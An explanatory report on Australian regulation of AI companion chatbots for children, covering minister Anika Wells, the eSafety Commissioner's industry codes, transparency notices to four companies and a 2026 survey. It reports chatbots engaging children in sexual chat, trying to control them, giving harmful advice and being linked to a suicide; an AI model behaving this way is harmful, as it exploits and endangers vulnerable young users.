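# Australian minister Anika Wells on AI companion chatbots and children

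## The minister, the regulator and the concern about companion chatbots before September 2025

Anika Wells, a Labor politician, has been Australia's Minister for Communications since May 2025, when she succeeded Michelle Rowland. Her portfolio covers online safety, including concerns about chatbots that companies sell as friends or partners. Some months before she took office, the Australian Senate had heard the concern that children were having long and often sexual conversations with these chatbots. Wells has supported the action taken on them by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's independent online safety regulator.

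Julie Inman Grant was eSafety Commissioner throughout 2024 and 2025, and was still Commissioner in March 2026, when her agency reported on four companion apps. She made the early public warnings about companion chatbots, several of them while Rowland was minister.

### Companions and assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company builds or markets to act as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. The regulator, eSafety, adds in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that these chatbots remember details about the user and "can seem caring or intimate". A general AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on the same kind of generative AI, but its maker presents it as a tool for finding information, studying or getting a task done.

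AI companions and assistants are not clearly distinct. Both now have memory, personalisation and a human manner, according to *Talking to machines*, a 2026 eSafety survey. Half of the surveyed children who had used an assistant had turned to it for personal or social reasons. eSafety's use of the word "companion" has also shifted. *AI chatbots and companions*, its February 2025 advisory, applies the word even to personalised tutors, fitness coaches and travel planners.

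eSafety was worried about the other end of the range. It counted more than 100 companions on the market by early 2025, including Character.AI, Replika and Talkie. Many were free and advertised on mainstream platforms, and they often had no way to enforce an age limit. Some allowed sexually explicit conversation, particularly for paying subscribers. Users could often shape a character's personality or pick a ready-made one, and eSafety's examples of ready-made ones include "the naughty classmate" and "the stepmother".

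### Who decides what

The minister proposes laws to Parliament, speaks for the government, and makes the detailed rules that some laws leave to her. The Commissioner registers industry codes, demands information from companies and enforces the Online Safety Act, the 2021 law that her powers come from. The government plays little part in decisions about codes. In an earlier round, the Commissioner accepted five of eight codes, found two inadequate and put off a decision on the last. The Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner makes decision industry codes* records only that the government "notes" her decision.

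Wells makes the rules on which platforms the under-16 social media law covers, but the Act requires her to ask for the Commissioner's advice first, which she did in June 2025. In a speech to the National Press Club that month, *Swimming between the digital flags*, Inman Grant said that the advice was already public and that it was "now up to the Minister to make the rules".

The Commissioner can use transparency notices to order companies to report how they meet the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which set out what the government expects of online services. She then publishes a summary of the answers. A company that refuses to report faces fines of up to A$825,000 a day, as Kaye (2025) reported for Reuters. eSafety says that sending a notice does not in itself show how worried it is about the company.

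### How an industry code becomes binding

Under the Online Safety Act, industry writes the first draft of the rules it will have to follow. According to eSafety, the Commissioner must begin by asking industry associations to write a code, consult the public on it and submit it to her. If she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards", she may register it, which makes it enforceable. She may write the rules herself, in what the Act calls an industry standard, only if she is not satisfied with the code. Parliament can disallow a standard, but not a code drafted by industry.

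The first round of codes dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* lists codes registered in June and September 2023. For two parts of the industry, Inman Grant wrote standards instead, which she registered in June 2024 and which took effect that December.

Once a code is in force, eSafety takes complaints, investigates possible breaches and can direct a company to comply, but it does not settle disputes between a user and a service. A company that breaches such a direction risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's September 2025 release *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. Elsewhere, eSafety has given the same figure for breaches of the codes themselves. The September wording is more exact and suggests that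 a company would normally receive a direction before it faced a penalty.

The chatbot rules came from the second round, the nine Age-Restricted Material Codes, which are meant to keep under-18s away from pornography, high-impact violence, and material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. The drafting took more than a year. Inman Grant asked for the codes in July 2024, with a deadline of 19 December. Industry asked for two extensions and got both, and the associations delivered drafts on 28 February and 27 March 2025.

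In April, the eSafety commissioner gave the associations her preliminary view that the drafts fell short, and eSafety published her reasons the following month. The drafts relied on parents to switch on protections that she thought should be on by default. Key codes had no age assurance (methods of checking or estimating a user's age), so a service might promise protections for children without knowing which of its users were children. She also said the drafts did not "sufficiently address harms relating to AI chatbot and companion services" that simulate sexual interactions. Industry had until 20 May to revise the drafts.

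In her June speech, Inman Grant announced that she would register the three codes for search engines, hosting services and internet providers. She wanted changes to the other six, including stronger protections around companion chatbots, and the associations had agreed the week before to make some of them. She promised a decision by the end of July and said she would write mandatory standards if the codes still fell short. She did not register the other six, including those that apply to companion chatbots, until 9 September 2025, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

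Wells became minister when the argument over companion chatbots was almost over. Inman Grant had objected to the drafts in April, a month earlier, and the Act gave Wells no part in deciding whether to register them.

### The under-16 social media law

Wells also inherited Australia's other large child-safety measure, the social media minimum age law, which Parliament passed on 29 November 2024 while Rowland was minister. The law left its starting date open, and on 29 July 2025 Wells set it for 10 December 2025, exactly a year after the law received Royal Assent. The Australian Government (2026) gave these dates in its reply to a Senate committee's report on the bill.

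The law requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Are 'Clear Danger' to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025) noted that these include Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. A platform that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but children who get round the restriction and parents who help them commit no offence under the law. Inman Grant objected to the word "ban" and preferred to call the measure a delay.

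"Reasonable steps" does not mean any one technology. In the June speech Inman Grant described what she expected to look for:

- a platform should find the under-16s who already have accounts, and stop new ones at sign-up
- it should combine several methods of age assurance, using the least intrusive that will work
- users should have an easy way to report an under-age account that the platform has missed
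- the platform should try to prevent workarounds, including the use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location
- it should measure how well all this works and report the results

She did not expect platforms to remove every child's account immediately, and eSafety has since judged them by their systems rather than by individual accounts they miss. According to talking points in eSafety's *Log 201 Document Set* (2026), a collection of internal papers, companies cut off about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. Inman Grant had said in June 2025 that platforms would have to satisfy her that their steps were reasonable. But in its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, delivered some months after the law began, eSafety described reasonable steps as "the high standard we must prove", and it had not yet reached a final finding.

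The law restricts companion chatbots less than its reputation might suggest. It governs who may hold an account on a listed social media platform, but not what a chatbot may say to a child, and it does not cover companion apps that are not age-restricted social media platforms. The codes regulate the material itself to protect everyone under 18, and they apply to app stores, device makers and AI services as well as social media. eSafety calls the two sets of rules complementary.

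Some members of Parliament had seen a gap in the age limit from the start. During the November 2024 debate, they pressed for a general duty on online services to protect their users. Rowland replied that the government had committed earlier that month to legislating a Digital Duty of Care, a commitment Wells also inherited.

### The February 2025 advisory and the "five hours a day" claim

eSafety issued its advisory on companions on 18 February 2025, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued online safety advisory on risks of AI chatbots*. It was the first in a new series for parents, teachers and policymakers.

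Much of the advisory concerns dependence. eSafety wrote that developers often design companions to keep a conversation going, and that heavy use may reduce the time a child spends with other people or make their company seem difficult and unsatisfying, leaving the child lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Sexualised conversations could blur a child's sense of how an adult ought to behave, which would make grooming easier. A child who asks about self-harm, drugs or eating disorders could get dangerous advice. Emotional attachment could also lead to spending where an app sells "exclusive" features. The advisory presents nearly all of these harms as things that "may" or "can" happen. The one case eSafety cited was the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in the United States, which it described as "linked" with such services. His mother had sued the owner of Character.AI, which sought to have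 the case dismissed and said that it had added safety features.

In the advisory, eSafety told parents to talk to their children and set limits, but it put the main responsibility on companies. In the accompanying release, *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*, Inman Grant said developers should build in safety from the outset "rather than applying fixes after harm has occurred". eSafety also said it would use its powers over codes and standards, as it was already doing in dealing with the associations.

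People most often connect the advisory with the claim that children as young as 10 were spending up to five hours a day with companions. In the advisory, eSafety wrote more vaguely that "recent reports" indicated some children were using chatbots "for hours daily". Inman Grant supplied the numbers, which varied from one occasion to the next.

The earliest version of the claim dates from a Senate hearing in late 2024. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Online safety court battles with X cost Aussies $60,000*, quoted her as saying that children in upper primary and lower secondary school were "starting to spend four to five hours a day on sexualised chatbots". She said eSafety had learned this two months earlier, and the report traced it to discussions with educators. In the June 2025 speech, she said that children "as young as 10" were spending up to five hours a day "in some instances", and that schools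 had told eSafety that companions had directed children to engage in harmful sexual acts. By September, according to Cyber Daily's *'Clear and present' danger* (2025), she had told ABC News that children of 10 and 11 were spending up to six hours a day with chatbots, "most of them sexualised chatbots". In October she gave a figure of five to six hours for fifth and sixth graders and named school nurses as the source, according to AMI's *'It's all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation'* (2025). Kaye's report for Reuters the same month, which cited the regulator, said children "as young as 13" were spending up to five hours.

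The day after the six-hour figure aired on television, a member of the public used Australia's freedom of information law to ask eSafety for the source. eSafety's *Decision on your freedom of information request* (2025), dated 10 November, reports that staff in two branches searched the agency's files, email and messaging system and found one document.

That document is an enquiry of 27 June 2024 from someone asking how to educate young people about the risks. eSafety released it, with the sender's details removed, as *LOG 136 Document Set* (2025). The writer passed on "first hand reports at multiple High Schools" of students having sexual conversations with AI characters. The students said they were addicted and spent "4-5+ hours a day" on the sites. Some were as young as Year 7, when Australian students are usually 12 or 13.

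The hours, the sexual content and the talk of addiction have some written support, though all of it is second-hand. The age of 10 has none, and six hours is a generous reading of "4-5+". This doesn't show that Inman Grant invented the unsupported details, because a request for documents will not turn up a conversation with a school nurse. She also says eSafety first heard the reports in about September or October 2024, after the June enquiry, which points to other informants. But nobody outside the agency can check what those informants said or how many children they were describing.

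Even if accurate, the claim describes the heaviest users whom some schools had noticed. Although it gave a regulator fair reason to start asking questions, it is weak evidence of how many Australian children used companions or for how long. Inman Grant called the reports "anecdotal" in the September 2025 release announcing the chatbot codes. eSafety surveyed children's use of companions and assistants in February and March 2026.

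## The 2025 codes and what Wells said about chatbots

Inman Grant registered six codes on 9 September 2025, adding to the three from June. The six cover app stores, device makers, messaging and gaming services, and a broad group of websites and apps that includes pornography sites and AI services. Social media has two codes, one for features such as posting and one for messaging.

No code deals only with companion chatbots. A stand-alone companion app normally falls under the code for "designated internet services", which covers most websites and apps. A companion built into a game, messaging service or social network falls under the code for that kind of service.

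### What a companion app must do

The rules for stand-alone apps are in eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025). They depend on whether a chatbot can generate any of five kinds of material:

- pornography
- high-impact sexually explicit material
- self-harm material, which in eSafety's usage includes encouragement of suicide or disordered eating
- high-impact violence
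- instructions for violence

The company itself separately rates the risk that Australian children will use its app to generate each of the five kinds of material, so an app might be high-risk for pornography and low-risk for violence. If an app exists mainly to generate one of the five, the company must treat that risk as high.

Where the risk is high, the company must check users' ages and keep children away from either the whole app or the restricted material. Where the risk is moderate, the company can do the same, or it can build systems that stop the chatbot from generating the material, test its models regularly and fix any problems found. Where the risk is low, the company doesn't have to do either. Age checks are compulsory only "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable".

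Inman Grant described the rule more simply in eSafety's release on its companion report. She said that companion providers must either prevent their chatbots from generating the material or use age assurance, and must also provide crisis and mental health information. On its face the code is stricter, because a high-risk app doesn't get that choice. But a company can escape these duties if its controls make the risk of generating the material "immaterial", and it then has to do only a more general risk assessment. So a company that blocks the material can avoid checking ages, much as she said.

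That exemption is narrow. In its *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025), eSafety reasons that this material almost always has significant consequences, so a risk is immaterial only if the chatbot is very unlikely to produce it. It gives "virtual girlfriend apps" as an example of a service more likely to be high-risk. It also warns that general-purpose services that prohibit the material usually carry some risk that users will get round the safeguards. The definition for stand-alone services does not mention companionship, so a general AI assistant can fall under the same rules.

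The duty to offer crisis information is weaker than Inman Grant's summary suggests. The code for stand-alone apps imposes it only on high-risk services, which must set up a place for safety information, including how to contact counselling and support services. The code suggests pop-ups as one way to draw attention to that information but does not require them. A company could meet this duty without having its chatbot interrupt a conversation about suicide.

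The codes accept photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks and a parent's confirmation, among other methods of age assurance. Companies cannot rely solely on users stating their own age or on terms of service that bar children. eSafety sets no minimum accuracy and leaves companies to decide how much error they can justify.

Much therefore depends on how companies judge their own products. A company must put its method and reasons in writing, and consider factors such as how many Australian children use the app each month and what controls the app has. eSafety can demand a compliance report only after the code has been in force for 12 months, but it can open an investigation sooner.

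Under eSafety's *Schedule 5 Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025), companions inside messaging and gaming services get a separate risk assessment from the rest of the service. The code's definition covers features designed to "simulate personal relationships through human-like conversations" if they can also generate restricted material. A service with many child account holders should count as higher-risk than one with few.

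The five kinds of material do not include emotional dependence, although eSafety had written about it at length in its February advisory. These duties also do not limit how long a child may talk to a companion, or stop a company from giving a 12-year-old an artificial boyfriend, as long as the chatbot avoids the restricted subjects.

### Penalties and start dates

The maximum penalty for a corporation is A$49.5 million, five times the maximum for an individual. The individual maximum is 30,000 penalty units, or A$9.9 million, based on the A$330 unit value when eSafety published its guidance in December 2025.

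Only a court can impose the penalty. eSafety can direct a company to comply, issue a formal warning or accept a binding undertaking. It can also ask the Federal Court to order a service to stop operating in Australia if the breaches are persistent, apparently wilful and put the community at serious risk.

The codes took effect in stages, with the first group starting on 27 December 2025 (eSafety, 2025). The codes that apply to companions, app stores and device makers followed on 9 March 2026. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* gives later age-check deadlines of 27 June 2026 for people logged in to search engines and 9 September 2026 for people downloading apps rated R18+. The app store rule matters for companions because it adds a check before a child can install an adult-rated app.

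### How the codes differ from the under-16 law

The codes and the under-16 social media law took shape at the same time. Inman Grant gave industry extra time to draft the codes partly so that it could take account of the new age limit, according to eSafety. They still work quite differently, as eSafety's guidance sets out:

| | Age-Restricted Material Codes | Under-16 social media law |
|---|---|---|
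| Age | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| What it restricts | Particular material | Holding an account |
| Services | Eight sections of the online industry, including AI services | Platforms with a significant purpose of enabling social interaction between users |
| Users | Anyone using the service in Australia | Account holders who ordinarily live in Australia |
| What the service does on finding a child | Keeps the child from the restricted material | Removes or deactivates the account and prevents a new one |
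| Start | 27 December 2025 or 9 March 2026, with some later deadlines | 10 December 2025 |

Most companion apps probably fall outside the under-16 law because it covers services that enable social interaction between "2 or more end-users", and a private conversation with a chatbot has only one. The law could cover a companion app where users also post and message one another, if that interaction is a significant purpose of the app.

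In April 2026, with both sets of rules in force, a 15-year-old and a 17-year-old might use a companion app that offers only private chats and that its maker has rated high-risk for sexual material. The under-16 law does not apply to the app, so it does not stop the 15-year-old from having an account. The code treats both teenagers as children, and the maker must check their ages and then block them from either the app or its sexual content. If the maker instead blocks all the restricted material well enough to make the risk immaterial, these rules do not require it to check anyone's age, and both teenagers can keep chatting for as long as they like.

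A social media platform that the law covers must take reasonable steps to stop the 15-year-old from holding an account. If those steps work, they also block access to any companion that requires an account. The 17-year-old can keep the account and use the companion, but eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires the platform to assess the risk of Australian children, including 17-year-olds, using the companion to generate restricted material. If the 15-year-old browses without logging in, the account rule no longer helps, but the codes still apply because they protect users with or without accounts.

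The 15-year-old can therefore lose an account used for talking to friends but keep one used for talking to an AI companion, because the rules restrict social media by age and companion chatbots by content.

### The October notices

While the codes were waiting to take effect, Inman Grant used a power she already had. On 16 October 2025, eSafety gave transparency notices to four companies, which it announced on 23 October:

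- Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI
- Glimpse.AI, which runs Nomi
- Chai Research, which runs Chai
- Chub AI, which runs a service of the same name

In its announcement, eSafety called Character.AI one of the most popular companions and cited a report that the service had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June. That figure covers users of all ages.

The companies had to describe their practices between 1 July and 30 September 2025. eSafety asked how they checked ages and enforced their terms of service, how many staff worked on safety, and what data had gone into their models. It also asked whether they tested the models for failures, and how they handled users' messages and the chatbots' replies.

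These questions came from the Basic Online Safety Expectations, not the codes, and the Expectations are not themselves enforceable. *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies* (Gordon and Levitan, 2025), a briefing from the law firm MinterEllison, lists steps that the Expectations suggest for generative AI, such as keeping harmful material out of training data, as far as practicable, or having systems detect and refuse harmful prompts. The notices could therefore show how the four services treated children, but they were not a finding that any company had broken the new rules. eSafety published the companies' answers in 2026.

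### The objection that the evidence was thin

A week after the announcement, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, published *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025). AEI accepted that more people were using chatbots, but argued that there was little evidence of their use, or of harm from them, in Australia. It said the government was relying on anecdotes and a few highly publicised cases (probably the American lawsuits over suicides).

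AEI's best example was Australia's education minister, who had said that chatbots were bullying children and telling them to kill themselves. He said this at the launch of a government-commissioned review of bullying that did not mention chatbots. AEI also argued that nobody had settled whether AI companions are more likely than human ones to behave badly. It suspected that politicians were acting partly because they benefit from being seen to support parents. But it praised the February advisory for treating parents as capable people.

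AEI was largely right about the evidence available in October 2025. Inman Grant herself called the reports of heavy use anecdotal. Better figures came only in 2026, when eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. It found that 8 per cent had ever used a companion, including 4 per cent in the past four weeks, and estimated that the 8 per cent represented around 200,000 children nationwide. That is a small minority but too many children to dismiss, and the figures don't measure harm.

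AEI was less careful about the regulator. It wrongly described the October notices as enforcement action. It also said that Inman Grant was a public servant overseeing the government's social media law, not an independent regulator. But she, not the minister, decided to register the codes.

In eSafety's September release, Inman Grant explained why she was acting early, saying she did not want children to become "casualties of powerful technologies thrust onto the market without guardrails". She repeated the remark when she announced the notices. It came before AEI's article but still answers the objection, because she did not think a regulator should wait for harm to become widespread before requiring safeguards.

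Her argument works better for the codes than for some of her broader warnings. Australia already treated pornography and similar material as unsuitable for under-18s, whatever its source. To justify extending that rule to chatbots, she needed to show only that they could produce such material for children, not that they had harmed large numbers of them. The claim that companion chatbots damage children's social development needs much stronger evidence, but the codes do not regulate such damage. The codes do burden adults, who keep their access to legal material but must prove their age on some services, as eSafety acknowledges in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

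### What Wells said in 2025

In 2025, Inman Grant made the detailed case against companion chatbots. There is no known statement by Wells from that year on the six registered codes or the October notices. She did speak often about online safety, though, and her remarks on other technologies show how she thought about the problem.

On 1 September, a reporter asked Wells whether age checks might spread from social media to pornography sites. According to a transcript from the office of the Minister for Communications, she replied that the government's trial of age assurance technology had begun as an attempt to deal with pornography. She did not mention that one of the codes awaiting registration would require pornography sites to check ages. She mainly argued that technology companies already use people's data commercially and could reasonably use "that same data and tech to keep kids safe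 online".

The next day she announced that the government would restrict "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake naked images of real people, and stalking apps that their targets cannot detect. Existing laws dealt with people who shared such images, an approach Wells compared to "putting an ambulance at the bottom of the cliff" in remarks her office published. She wanted to "stop it at the source", perhaps by having the eSafety Commissioner block the apps from app stores or by making platforms take them down. She had not settled on a method and said she would take advice from experts.

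Wells came closest to commenting on the codes in a television interview that same day, a week before Inman Grant registered the final six. She said there were "now industry codes that do more, but not enough" (Minister for Communications, *Interview Sky News*), but did not specify which codes she meant. She justified the remark by referring to data on "how many kids are dying as a result of activity online", which concerned the internet in general rather than chatbots.

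Wells spoke about chatbots at the National Press Club on 3 December, a week before the under-16 law started. Ron Mizen of the *Australian Financial Review* asked how she was looking at AI, given the AI content reaching children. Her first answer was about other platforms, so he asked again. She then mentioned the plan to ban nudify apps, "some early work" that Inman Grant had done on AI bots, and the new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and advises on their risks. She called it "work in progress", according to the transcript from the communications minister's office.

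By then, Inman Grant had done more than "early work". She had registered binding rules for companion apps nearly three months earlier and had ordered four companies to explain themselves. At the same event, Mark Riley of the Seven Network asked why the government did not ban online content that tells children how to kill themselves. Wells agreed that he had a good point and then talked about the Digital Duty of Care, on which the government was consulting. She did not mention that the new codes would restrict children's access to that kind of material.

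The duty of care was central to Wells's argument. When people kept asking why the under-16 law did not deal with harmful content, AI, or whatever app teenagers might move to next, she called their questions the "what-abouts", and said in both September and December that the duty of care was the answer. In her view, the separate problems of nudify apps and under-age accounts both arose because technology companies made money from Australian users without having to protect them. Each measure moved some of the burden from victims and parents to the companies, and a general duty would cover whatever the specific laws had missed. She applied the same principle to the under-16 law, telling the Press Club that it would not punish children or parents.

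She made a more hopeful version of the argument on 10 December, the day the under-16 law took effect. In a speech published by her office, she recalled that car makers had once said compulsory seatbelts would break their business model. Families now choose cars for their safety features, and she suggested that technology companies could compete on safety too. The comparison fits companion apps less easily, because a child may well prefer an app with fewer restrictions.

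A general duty has a clear advantage over rules like the codes because it can apply to a new kind of product, or to a harm such as dependence that does not fit a list of restricted material, without a regulator first having to write another rule. When Wells offered the duty as the answer in December 2025, it was still a proposal, and the code for companion apps was three months from taking effect. Parliament passed the duty on 25 November 2026, as Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reported.

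## The codes take effect and companies respond, January to August 2026

The codes that apply to companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026, six months after Inman Grant registered them. In eSafety's announcement, she compared them with the age limits that keep children out of bars and casinos, and promised to hold companies to account for "failures or foot-dragging".

A week before the deadline, most companies did not look ready. Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products for *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). Its journalists tested prompts for restricted content, read the companies' published terms and took statements from some. Nine services had introduced age assurance or announced plans for it.

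Another 11 services filtered restricted content for everyone or planned to block Australian users, and either step would also comply with the codes. The reporters found no sign that the remaining 30 had taken steps to comply. Companion chatbot makers did especially badly. Three-quarters had no filter or age assurance in place or planned, and one-sixth had not published the email address that the codes require for reporting suspected breaches.

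### How the industry responded

Jennifer Duxbury, head of policy at DIGI, one of the industry associations behind the codes, had led the drafting of the AI code. She told Reuters that eSafety was trying to notify chatbot services about the rules, but that "any service operating in Australia is responsible for understanding its legal obligations". Her answer points to a weakness in industry-written rules, which also bind small foreign companies that had no part in the drafting and may not know about them.

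Character.AI made the largest change of any companion company. In late October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. eSafety had announced its transparency notices only days before, but they were not the only pressure on the company, which was also facing lawsuits in the United States over its young users. According to eSafety, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for Australian under-18s and introduced age assurance in Australia in early 2026.

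Among other companion makers, Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi told Reuters that they planned to comply but did not explain how. HammerAI said it would block Australian users at first. Replika had begun introducing either age assurance or a blanket filter.

The makers of the largest general assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, had done the same. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had no age assurance or text filter, and xAI did not respond to Reuters. eSafety expected the social media rules on pornography to change nothing for Meta's Facebook, because Facebook's terms already ban it.

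eSafety also warned that it might act against "gatekeeper services", meaning the search engines and app stores through which people find chatbots. This could matter more than the threat of fines. A small company overseas may ignore an Australian regulator, but it would find it harder to do without Apple and Google. Apple did not respond to Reuters, though it had said on its website that it would use "reasonable methods" to stop minors in Australia from downloading adult apps. Google declined to comment.

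### What the four companies told eSafety

Later in March, eSafety published its summary of the answers from the four companion companies that had received notices in October. The answers cover July to September 2025, before the codes applied to these services.

None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on self-reported ages, app store ratings, or both. Apple's store enforced those ratings only if a parent had switched on parental controls.

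The companies differed more in how they responded to dangerous conversations. The table shows their answers to eSafety. "New" child abuse material means material nobody has yet identified and catalogued, so a company cannot find it by matching files against a database.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an under-age user | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |
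| Referred users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No; it did not look for self-harm |
| Models with no check of users' messages for new child abuse material | None | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Models with no check of the chatbot's output for it | None | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of each company's AI models, and they suggest that Nomi used about six models and Chai and Chub AI about nine each. One unchecked model might handle most of a company's conversations or hardly any, so the percentages don't measure how many conversations went through unchecked models. Some models, such as those that only monitor safety, did not need these checks, and eSafety left them out of its criticism.

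Character.AI did best, but when it detected new child abuse material in a user's message, it did not ban the user or report the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It did report material already catalogued. Chai and Nomi did not say that they reported any child abuse material to the authorities. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for such material, which eSafety called inappropriate for unlawful content.

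eSafety lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to support for self-harm. But Chai also said that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched the user to a different model that provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety published both statements without reconciling them, so Chai's answer is harder to judge.

The companies also knew little about how well their tools worked. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools, and Nomi no longer recorded them. None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, which looks for signs of growing distress in a conversation. Chai said the technique did not suit fictional storytelling. Nomi argued that a well-trained model learns to recognise distress by itself.

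Only Character.AI reported a measure aimed at long sessions, a notice to under-18 users after an hour on the service. Three of the companies, all except Chub AI, used people's past conversations to tune their models. This can make a companion more personal, but eSafety warned that it can also lead a user towards harmful conversations.

eSafety did not test any of these answers. It expected companies to respond truthfully and published what they told it. The findings are therefore most convincing where a company admitted a failure, since it had little reason to invent one, and least convincing where it described a safeguard. Inman Grant later made much the same point about regulation in general. In November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she asked for stronger powers to examine how AI systems work because company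 assurances could not establish whether safeguards were effective.

### What changed after the notices

Chub AI withdrew from Australia by blocking Australian internet addresses. In its press release, eSafety presented this as a result of the notice process, but its full report dates the block to 1 October 2025, two weeks before it sent the notices. If that date is right, the formal notice did not prompt the decision, though earlier contact with eSafety might have. Before it left, Chub AI had responded to some Australian searches with a message that the law restricted the content, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN". Teenagers who already know how to get round a geographic block can still reach the site, although the block stops casual visitors.

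Chai reported that it had stopped offering free chat in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect. Requiring a subscription will put off many children, but it does not in itself verify age. Nomi promised "further age assurance functionality" and said it had added a hidden instruction telling its companions to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm.

The notices probably helped, though the approaching codes and the American lawsuits also pressed companies to change. Inman Grant could not fine a company for failing to meet the Expectations, yet within six months one of the four companies had left and another had stopped children from chatting.

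### Wells and the two-in-three figure

Wells discussed the findings on ABC television on 24 March. Asked what the eSafety Commissioner had found, she said that in the past month "two out of three young Australians are using AI chatbots". She said the problem was that chatbots have "no moral compass" and are not there to look after a child's health. She said she knew of cases in which they had led children towards suicidal thoughts, and called that harm "very real".

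Wells's figure came from eSafety's survey of children, which found that 66 per cent had used an AI companion or an AI assistant in the previous four weeks. "Two out of three" is a fair rounding, and "chatbots" is a fair word for both products. But only 4 per cent of the children had used a companion, while 65 per cent had used an assistant.

A viewer could easily have missed the difference, because the interview followed a report on four companion services and Wells moved directly from the two-in-three figure to suicide. Inman Grant was clearer in the press release. She said that 79 per cent of children had used either kind of chatbot, and that most had used an assistant and 8 per cent a companion.

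Wells did not say where the instances of harm had occurred. Three weeks earlier, Reuters had noted that Australia had no reports of chatbot-linked violence or self-harm, so she probably meant cases overseas.

Wells said companies now had to make their chatbots' content age-appropriate or face fines of up to A$49.5 million, and that "we're going to come down on them like a tonne of bricks". This was her first clear public support for the chatbot codes, though she simplified how they work, since only a court can impose that penalty. When the interviewer asked whether the government could do anything besides fine companies, Wells did not mention the threat to use app stores and search engines.

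### What the August survey found

eSafety published the full survey in August 2026 as *Talking to machines*. It recruited 1,950 children through their parents from a commercial online panel, and set quotas so that the sample resembled the national population in age, sex, location and income area. People who join such panels may still differ from those who don't. Children may also have hidden their use of companions, especially from the parents who had signed them up.

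Seventy per cent of children had used ChatGPT, by far the most popular service, and 5 per cent had used Character.AI, the most popular companion chatbot. One child in six used a chatbot at least daily.

The most important finding is that half of the children who used assistants had turned to one for personal or social reasons, such as health advice. They make up about 39 per cent of all the children surveyed, nearly five times the share who had ever tried a companion. This gives some support to Wells's habit of treating chatbots as one problem. If the concern is children confiding in a machine, most who do so use products that companies sell for homework.

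Among children who used AI assistants, 46 per cent had asked for personal advice, compared with 28 per cent of those who used AI companions. Companion users were more likely to have used them socially, for example to role play or flirt (43 per cent, against 28 per cent of assistant users). But eSafety based the companion figures on only 77 children, so they are rough.

Companion use was higher among children who may be more vulnerable:

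- 17 per cent of those with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7 per cent of children without a disability
- 27 per cent of gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse teenagers had, compared with 8 per cent of straight teenagers, though the first group had only 96 members

Among parents whose child had used an AI companion, 43 per cent knew about it, compared with 85 per cent for AI assistants. This weakens the case for any policy that relies mainly on parental supervision, and supports Inman Grant's earlier objection to safeguards that parents must switch on.

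One in five children who had used either kind of chatbot reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common was a chatbot trying to control them (13 per cent), followed by hateful remarks about a group of people (9 per cent) and harmful advice (6 per cent). Five per cent of teenage users said a chatbot had shown them sexual images or engaged in sexual chat. Good experiences were also common, and 85 per cent said a chatbot had made them feel positive emotions, such as happiness or reassurance.

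eSafety asked most of its questions about assistants and companions together, so these headline figures cannot show which kind is more harmful. Nor can the survey test the old claim that children spend five hours a day with companions, because it asked how often children used chatbots, not for how long. It also ended five days before the codes took effect. It is a useful baseline, but only a later survey could show whether the rules worked.

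### Enforcement of the codes

eSafety first enforced the new codes in May 2026, against a "nudify" service based in Argentina. The service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, and its owner had not answered the regulator. eSafety (2026) gave it 14 days to protect children, and said it could otherwise seek a penalty or order search engines to remove links to the site.

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* dates this action to 19 May. An entry for 16 June cites the same two rules on age checks and may concern the same service. A third, dated 6 November, involves a messaging, gaming or similar service that did not assess its risks or explain them to eSafety when asked. eSafety withheld the names in all three entries. One of the services could be a companion chatbot, but by 20 November eSafety had not publicly named any companion service as breaking the codes. The list also includes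 Telegram and Roblox, but under the older standards for unlawful material.

eSafety was also working less publicly. With the August survey it issued a press release, *From homework to heartache*, in which it said it was requiring AI providers to demonstrate how they met the codes. It now gave the maximum penalty as A$54.6 million, which would fit a rise in the penalty unit from A$330 to A$364.

### Early results of the under-16 law

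The under-16 social media law is the best available test of how well Australia can enforce an age rule, because it began three months before the chatbot codes and eSafety has measured its effects. Platforms cut off 4.7 million accounts in December, but Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 10 to 17, so many children must have had several accounts. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many children left social media.

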